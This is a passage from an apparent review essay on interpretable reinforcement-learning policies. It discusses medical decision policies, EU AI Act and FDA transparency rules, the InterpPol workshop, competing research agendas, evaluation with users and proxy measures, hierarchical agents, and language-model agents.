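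### Reasons or results

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London disagrees that medicine should insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it helps. Theories about how treatments work have often been wrong. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, showing that a treatment works can matter more than explaining how.

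Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam make a similar recommendation by a different argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They doubt that current explanation methods can justify a decision about an individual patient. A saliency map may highlight part of a chest X-ray without showing what the model found there, so the doctor assumes it found what she would have looked for. They would rely instead on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other hospitals.

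People who want readable models can agree with most of this. Rudin criticizes post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions at least as harshly, and concludes that hospitals should use models that don't need them. Ghassemi and colleagues mainly criticize explanations of opaque models, so their argument does little to weaken the case for a decision tree with two tests that itself chooses the treatment.

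London's argument is harder to answer, but it depends on evidence that a treatment works in patients, and a policy learned only from records has no such evidence. Aspirin was already relieving people's pain, whereas the AI Clinician had only an estimated value, from a method that could rank doing nothing above treatment. Someone has to decide whether such a policy is safe enough to try on patients, and reading it can reveal flaws that the estimate doesn't show, such as leaving the sickest patients untreated. London's position becomes much stronger once a policy has passed a good randomised trial. If an opaque policy then saved more lives than a readable one in a fair comparison, it would be hard to justify giving patients the readable one.

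Doctors can also misjudge a policy they read. Komorowski and colleagues cite evidence that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can reduce survival. A doctor might wrongly reject a policy because it tolerates a blood pressure of 60, or approve one because it makes the same mistakes she would. Validation on past records can mislead too. Festor and colleagues mention a kidney injury alert that performed well on past data but made patients' outcomes worse in use. A hospital therefore has good reason to read a policy before a trial, but should still run the trial if the policy seems sound.

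### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must come with instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against over-reliance, and being able to override or stop them. Article 14 also refers to available "interpretation tools and methods", so it evidently allows an opaque model accompanied by explanations.

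Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers only uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as emergency patient triage. A program that recommends sepsis treatment would normally count as high-risk by a separate route, as a medical device, so its patients would not get this right from Article 86.

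The EU has postponed some of these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical force until the rules that define the high-risk category apply.

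US law exempts some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, data and supporting evidence. A readable policy would make this account easier to provide, but the FDA doesn't require a particular type of model.

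A program that advises on shock would probably fail to qualify anyway, because a doctor in an emergency has no time for such a review. The FDA would then regulate it as a device, but could still authorise it, as it has many devices that use neural networks. Neither EU nor US law therefore requires an interpretable policy in the sense used here. Both call for information that people can use, but let developers decide whether to provide it through the policy's own form or through documents and explanations.

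### Driving, power grids and farming

A self-driving car can kill people, as a wrong dose of medicine can, but its passengers have no time to read its policy before it brakes. A readable policy is mainly useful to engineers and regulators, who can examine it before the car goes on sale. They can also test the car in simulators and on tracks, so they depend less on reading the policy than a hospital does, although both kinds of test may miss rare situations. The EU leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle safety law rather than the AI Act's own articles.

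Power grids are easier to simulate because engineers understand the physics well, so they can check a proposed switch before making it. A bad decision can still black out a city, and human operators usually remain responsible for the network. An operator with several minutes to consider a recommendation could find a short rule useful. The AI Act lists safety components of electricity networks as high-risk, so Articles 13 and 14 apply to them, but it exempts them from the right to an explanation in Article 86.

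In farming, the stakes are usually lower and testing is simpler. Kohler and colleagues name gym-DSSAT as a benchmark for interpretable methods in their workshop paper. It turns a crop simulator into a reinforcement learning problem in which an agent can decide, for example, when to fertilise maize. A farmer could try the policy on one field for a season, and would lose part of a harvest if the advice were bad. She may still want a readable policy because she has to carry it out herself and can adapt a short rule to what she knows about her soil.

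### Readable agents where nothing requires them

Kohler and colleagues ask whether researchers should build interpretable agents even where transparency isn't imperative. In their survey, Glanois and colleagues list possible benefits. Engineers could find and correct faults more easily, and the agents might need less data, train more easily and transfer better to new tasks. The survey presents the gains in training and transfer as expectations, and the evidence is stronger for some benefits than for others.

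The best evidence that interpretable policies are useful comes from debugging. Researchers found by reading decision trees that the Pong agent relied on its opponent's paddle, which they could then remove from its inputs, and that the lava-room agent never looked for the goal. Both agents scored well in training, so their rewards gave no reason to look for a fault.

Still, an engineer with a simulator that is easy to run can find many such faults without reading the policy. Tests on the altered Atari games exposed shortcuts in opaque agents because the scores fell when the games changed. But the engineer has to think of the right alteration among many possible ones. If she can read a decision tree and see that it never uses the goal, she knows which one to try. When an agent does fail, a readable policy also helps her decide whether to change the inputs, the reward or the training conditions.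 This saves effort, though nobody has measured the saving against the effort of building the readable state description.

The case that readable policies generalise better is weaker. The racing programs drove better than networks on new tracks, but their designers had built in a lot of engineering knowledge. In the altered Atari games, readable states gave only partial protection. Relative coordinates made a neural network far more robust there without making its decisions easier to read. Some of the benefit credited to readable policies may therefore come from good inputs, which an opaque policy can also use.

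If the designer of a game-playing or warehouse agent already has meaningful features, she has little to lose by training a small tree and comparing its reward with a network's before choosing between them. If she would have to build an object detector first, or accept a large drop in reward, testing an opaque agent under many conditions will often be a better use of her time. She can also use the network to act and look for possible faults in a tree distilled from it. The network may not share those faults, but she can check in the simulator within minutes, which a doctor treating a patient in shock can't do.

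## What a research agenda should address

A designer considering a small decision tree has no general way to tell, before training one, whether a good one exists for her problem. If she does train one, she can't easily show that it is more readable than someone else's program. Several researchers have listed gaps like these and proposed what the field should work on next. Their proposals differ mainly because they disagree about what is holding the field back.

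Kohler and colleagues, in their 2024 workshop paper, attribute the field's difficulties to the lack of a common paradigm. They ask why learn readable policies at all, how to define, compare and learn them, and which problems and state descriptions suit them. Glanois and colleagues are more concerned that existing methods make only parts of an agent readable. They want its inputs, models and decision-making to be readable together, and they ask how much that would reduce performance and increase computing time, and how to evaluate the result.

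*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) lists reinforcement learning as the last of its ten challenges and asks which constraints keep a policy both readable and accurate, when such a policy exists, and whether researchers can simplify the state space. In a journal survey published in October 2026, Saulières calls for comparisons between methods, more varied metrics, user studies and interfaces, because most papers don't compare their method with any other or test it on people.

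### What became of InterpPol

Kohler and colleagues founded the InterpPol workshop to build a community around their questions. They had counted only one earlier venue devoted to the subject. The workshop's home page, *Workshop on Interpretable Policies in Reinforcement Learning @ RLC-2024* (2024), lists three doctoral students and a professor as organisers and gives the date as 9 August 2024, at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Amherst, Massachusetts. InterpPol's *call for papers* (2024) added formal verification and real-world applications to the topics. Researchers could submit work they had already published, because the workshop would have no proceedings.

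InterpPol's organisers hoped to draft a position paper on standards during the event, and planned an online discussion group and a series of seminars. The event's home page describes only the 2024 edition and mentions no position paper.

Two months after the workshop, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), including some of its organisers, presented INTERPRETER in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. The method produces compact tree programs. They report that these programs match the expert policies they learned from on a varied set of tasks, and that people can edit them to correct misaligned behaviour in Atari games. This is a practical reason to want a readable policy, since an engineer can seldom correct a specific behaviour of a neural network by changing a single parameter.

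### Definitions or applications first

Kohler and colleagues think the community needs definitions and a formal research paradigm. Rachum and colleagues take a similar position on explanations, citing Freiesleben and König's warning that researchers routinely propose explanation methods without defining what the methods explain, which makes it hard to test two methods on the same thing. Rachum and colleagues therefore define the target, a behaviour, and deliberately leave "explanation" undefined, so that a saliency map, a chart and a paragraph can all be compared as explanations of it.

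Glanois and colleagues also want more precise definitions, but they suggest building metrics around particular ethical, legal, operational or usability goals. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a good reason to start from how a model will be used. People might reject a small model for loan decisions because it leaves out many aspects of an applicant's credit history, yet accept a larger one with a good visual display. A general definition that equated readability with having few parts would wrongly favor the small model.

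Researchers need to name a reader, a task and a time limit before they start, but they don't need a definition of interpretability that covers every case. For example, "a nurse can predict the policy's next treatment for nine patients in ten, with a minute for each" is precise enough to test on a decision tree or a program. A general definition would be worth having if several groups tested definitions like this and the same policies did well under all of them. If the rankings differed, any effort spent beforehand debating what "interpretable" means would have been wasted.

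So far researchers have proposed more measures since 2024 without agreeing on what they measure.

### Tests on people or substitutes for them

The workshop paper asks how to measure interpretability without user studies, while Saulières thinks researchers should at least test every explanation method on people, because people use the explanations. Saulières cites a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that covers both views. It includes tests with experts on their real tasks, tests with lay people, and formal measures without human participants.

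Some substitutes come closer to real use than counting parts does. Wäldchen and colleagues used the board game Connect Four to compare methods that mark the important parts of an input. An agent sees only the squares a method marks, and the method does well if the agent can still win. This shows whether the marked squares contain enough information to play well, but a person might still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

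Large experiments need some substitute for testing every policy with people. The largest evaluation of readable policies so far covered about 40,000 distilled policies. If twenty people each spent ten minutes on every policy, they would need about 133,000 hours in total, compared with 200 hours for a sample of 60. Researchers could use such a sample to check whether running time or program size ranks policies in the same order as people's performance does, then use the better measure for the rest. That evaluation involved no people, and the Ms. Pac-Man study tested explanations of opaque agents rather than readable policies. Both kinds of work have advanced since 2024, but neither has provided this check.

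In user studies, participants respond to an explanation and its interface together, which complicates the results. Saulières considers a good interface as important as a good method. For example, ASQ-IT, described by Rachum and colleagues, lets a person ask for recordings of a driving agent in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. If participants learned more from ASQ-IT than from a fixed set of clips, the reason could be which clips they saw or that they could ask for them. A fair comparison would have to vary these one at a time.

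### Readable policies or better explanations

Kohler and colleagues argue that researchers should go beyond explanations, because saliency maps may misrepresent how an agent decides and don't show why a marked object matters. Rudin and her co-authors agree, but in 2021 they knew of no general method for producing readable, well-performing policies in deep reinforcement learning. Most of the progress they saw was in explaining networks after training. Saulières counts both readable policies and after-training explanations as "explanations" and doesn't ask researchers to choose between them.

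Glanois and colleagues describe a compromise, which is to keep the network but penalise it during training for being hard to understand. One such penalty, which researchers developed outside reinforcement learning, favours networks that a small decision tree can imitate. For an agent, the designer could maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,T(\pi)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $T(\pi)$ is the number of leaves in the smallest tree that copies the policy well, and $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf.

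This could help with the imitation gap, in which a small tree fails because it copies a policy too complex for it. In the earlier example, the short path earns 10 but requires a tree with at least 1,024 leaves, while the safe path earns 6 with, say, three. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the short path scores at most −0.24 and the safe path 5.97. The network would then learn to take the safe path, and a small tree could copy it. But with a penalty of 0.001 per leaf, the short path could score nearly 9 and would again be the better choice. Glanois and colleagues warn that such penalties don't guarantee a readable result, because the network can still become complicated if the reward is high enough.

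The choice between the two programmes also depends on the problem. There is little reason to explain a network when someone can find a good readable policy instead. If no such policy exists, the remaining options are to improve the explanations, change the problem or accept a worse policy. Researchers can't settle the dispute in general without knowing how often each case occurs.

### Small exact models or partly readable hierarchies

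Glanois and colleagues argue that tasks such as driving need agents that are readable throughout, but current methods seem unable to produce them. They compare learning a readable policy to writing a program automatically, which is NP-hard, so the search may become impractical as tasks grow. They suggest composing readable parts into larger ones, as programmers do. They also accept a weaker goal, a hierarchy in which people can read how the agent chooses its subgoals but not how it carries them out.

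Hierarchies are already common. Of the 54 works that Saulières counts as learning a readable policy directly, 20 use a hierarchy, more than use rules or trees, although only 12 of the 20 focus on interpretability. More recently, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Guidance* (Emunds, 2025) combines a symbolic policy at the top with skills that are neural networks.

Such a hierarchy helps more when the danger is in its readable top level than when it is in an opaque skill. Rudin and her co-authors give the example of a robot that helps elderly people with daily tasks. Suppose its top level is "fetch the pills, fill a glass, bring both", and it starts again after any interruption. A reader could notice that the robot might deliver the pills twice, but not that it grips a person's wrist too hard, because the grip is an opaque skill.

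Engineers would have to check that skill by other means. Saulières recommends statistical model checking, which samples an agent's behaviour to estimate how confident engineers can be that it satisfies a stated property. If the robot stayed within its force limit in all of 3,000 independent trials, an engineer could be 95% confident that it exceeds the limit in fewer than 1 trial in 1,000, provided the trials resemble real use.

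Exact methods that search for the best small tree avoid such gaps, but they still work only on problems with up to several thousand states. Partly readable hierarchies therefore seem the more realistic goal for robots and cars for now. Designers of these hierarchies should state which level is readable instead of calling the whole agent interpretable.

### Which questions have to wait for others

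The state description should come first, because whether a small policy exists depends on the features it can use. In the robot example, Rudin and her co-authors leave this step until last, after the engineer has checked that a readable policy exists and searched for it. In Pong, for example, a tree can be much smaller if it receives the difference between the heights of the ball and the paddle instead of the two heights. People who would rather explain a network need meaningful features too. Since 2024, researchers have made clear progress on this for video games, with object lists for more games and vision-language models that propose features, but less for hospitals, where records still omit much of what doctors see.

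Comparing different kinds of policy requires a shared measure of readability. Kohler and colleagues noted in 2024 that no tool existed for comparing a tree with a program. Suppose a tree with eight leaves scores 60 on a task and a program with thirty lines scores 80. The program may score higher because programs suit the task better, or because thirty lines can encode a more complex policy than eight leaves. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the best tree and the best program within the same budget, such as a fixed reading time. Without that comparison, she can't answer the workshop's question of whether trees are easier to learn than programs. The running time and size of unfolded code now provide a common scale, but nobody has shown that equal scores on it mean equal effort for a reader.

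Once the features and budget are set, a designer can ask precisely whether any policy within the budget earns a given reward. *Interpretable Machine Learning* calls for a simple test that would answer this before anyone develops an algorithm. That test would help explain why the racing programs of Verma and colleagues drove slightly worse than the networks. Perhaps the search fell short because it imitated a network, or perhaps no short program drives as well. An exact tree search that runs to completion is already such a test, because it proves that no tree of the permitted size does better. SPOT has added another exact method since 2024, but no quick test for large problems has appeared. The proof by Allender and colleagues means that sometimes no policy within the budget will earn the reward.

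The same question could matter in law. Rudin has proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. In a survey, she and her co-authors expect that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes. Nobody knows how to prove this for a treatment policy of realistic size, so the rule would effectively ban black boxes even where no interpretable policy performs well.

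Research has progressed furthest on how to learn readable policies, perhaps because researchers can measure reward without settling any other question. Marton and colleagues made it possible to train ordinary trees directly with standard algorithms, and they believe their method could become the foundation for a new class of interpretable agents. But it is still unclear, as Glanois and colleagues found, whether direct training or copying a network works better. Direct training did better with small trees, while a much larger copied tree did better on LunarLander.

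The workshop's opening question, why anyone should learn readable policies, cannot be fully answered until the other questions are. Researchers have shown that reading a tree can reveal faults. To show that it does so more efficiently than testing a network, they could plant the same faults in a tree and a network, then record how many engineers find them and how long it takes. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) applies a similar standard to explanation methods.

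### Agents built on language models

None of the four agendas lists language-model agents among its open problems. Saulières's 2026 survey covers papers only up to 2024. Rachum and colleagues come closer in their 2026 paper. Their first example of a failure worth explaining is a chatbot trained with human feedback that declared its love to a journalist. They also mention that a behaviour measure could describe word choice.

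The existing questions apply unevenly to agents built on large language models. When the state is a conversation, people can already read its words, so finding meaningful features is less of an obstacle. A decision tree with eight leaves cannot realistically replace a large language model, so questions about learning small policies hardly apply to the model itself. They would apply again if the model wrote a short program that then chose the actions. An engineer could read, test and edit that program without understanding the network that wrote it, but an agent that consults the language model at every step would still need explanations and monitoring.
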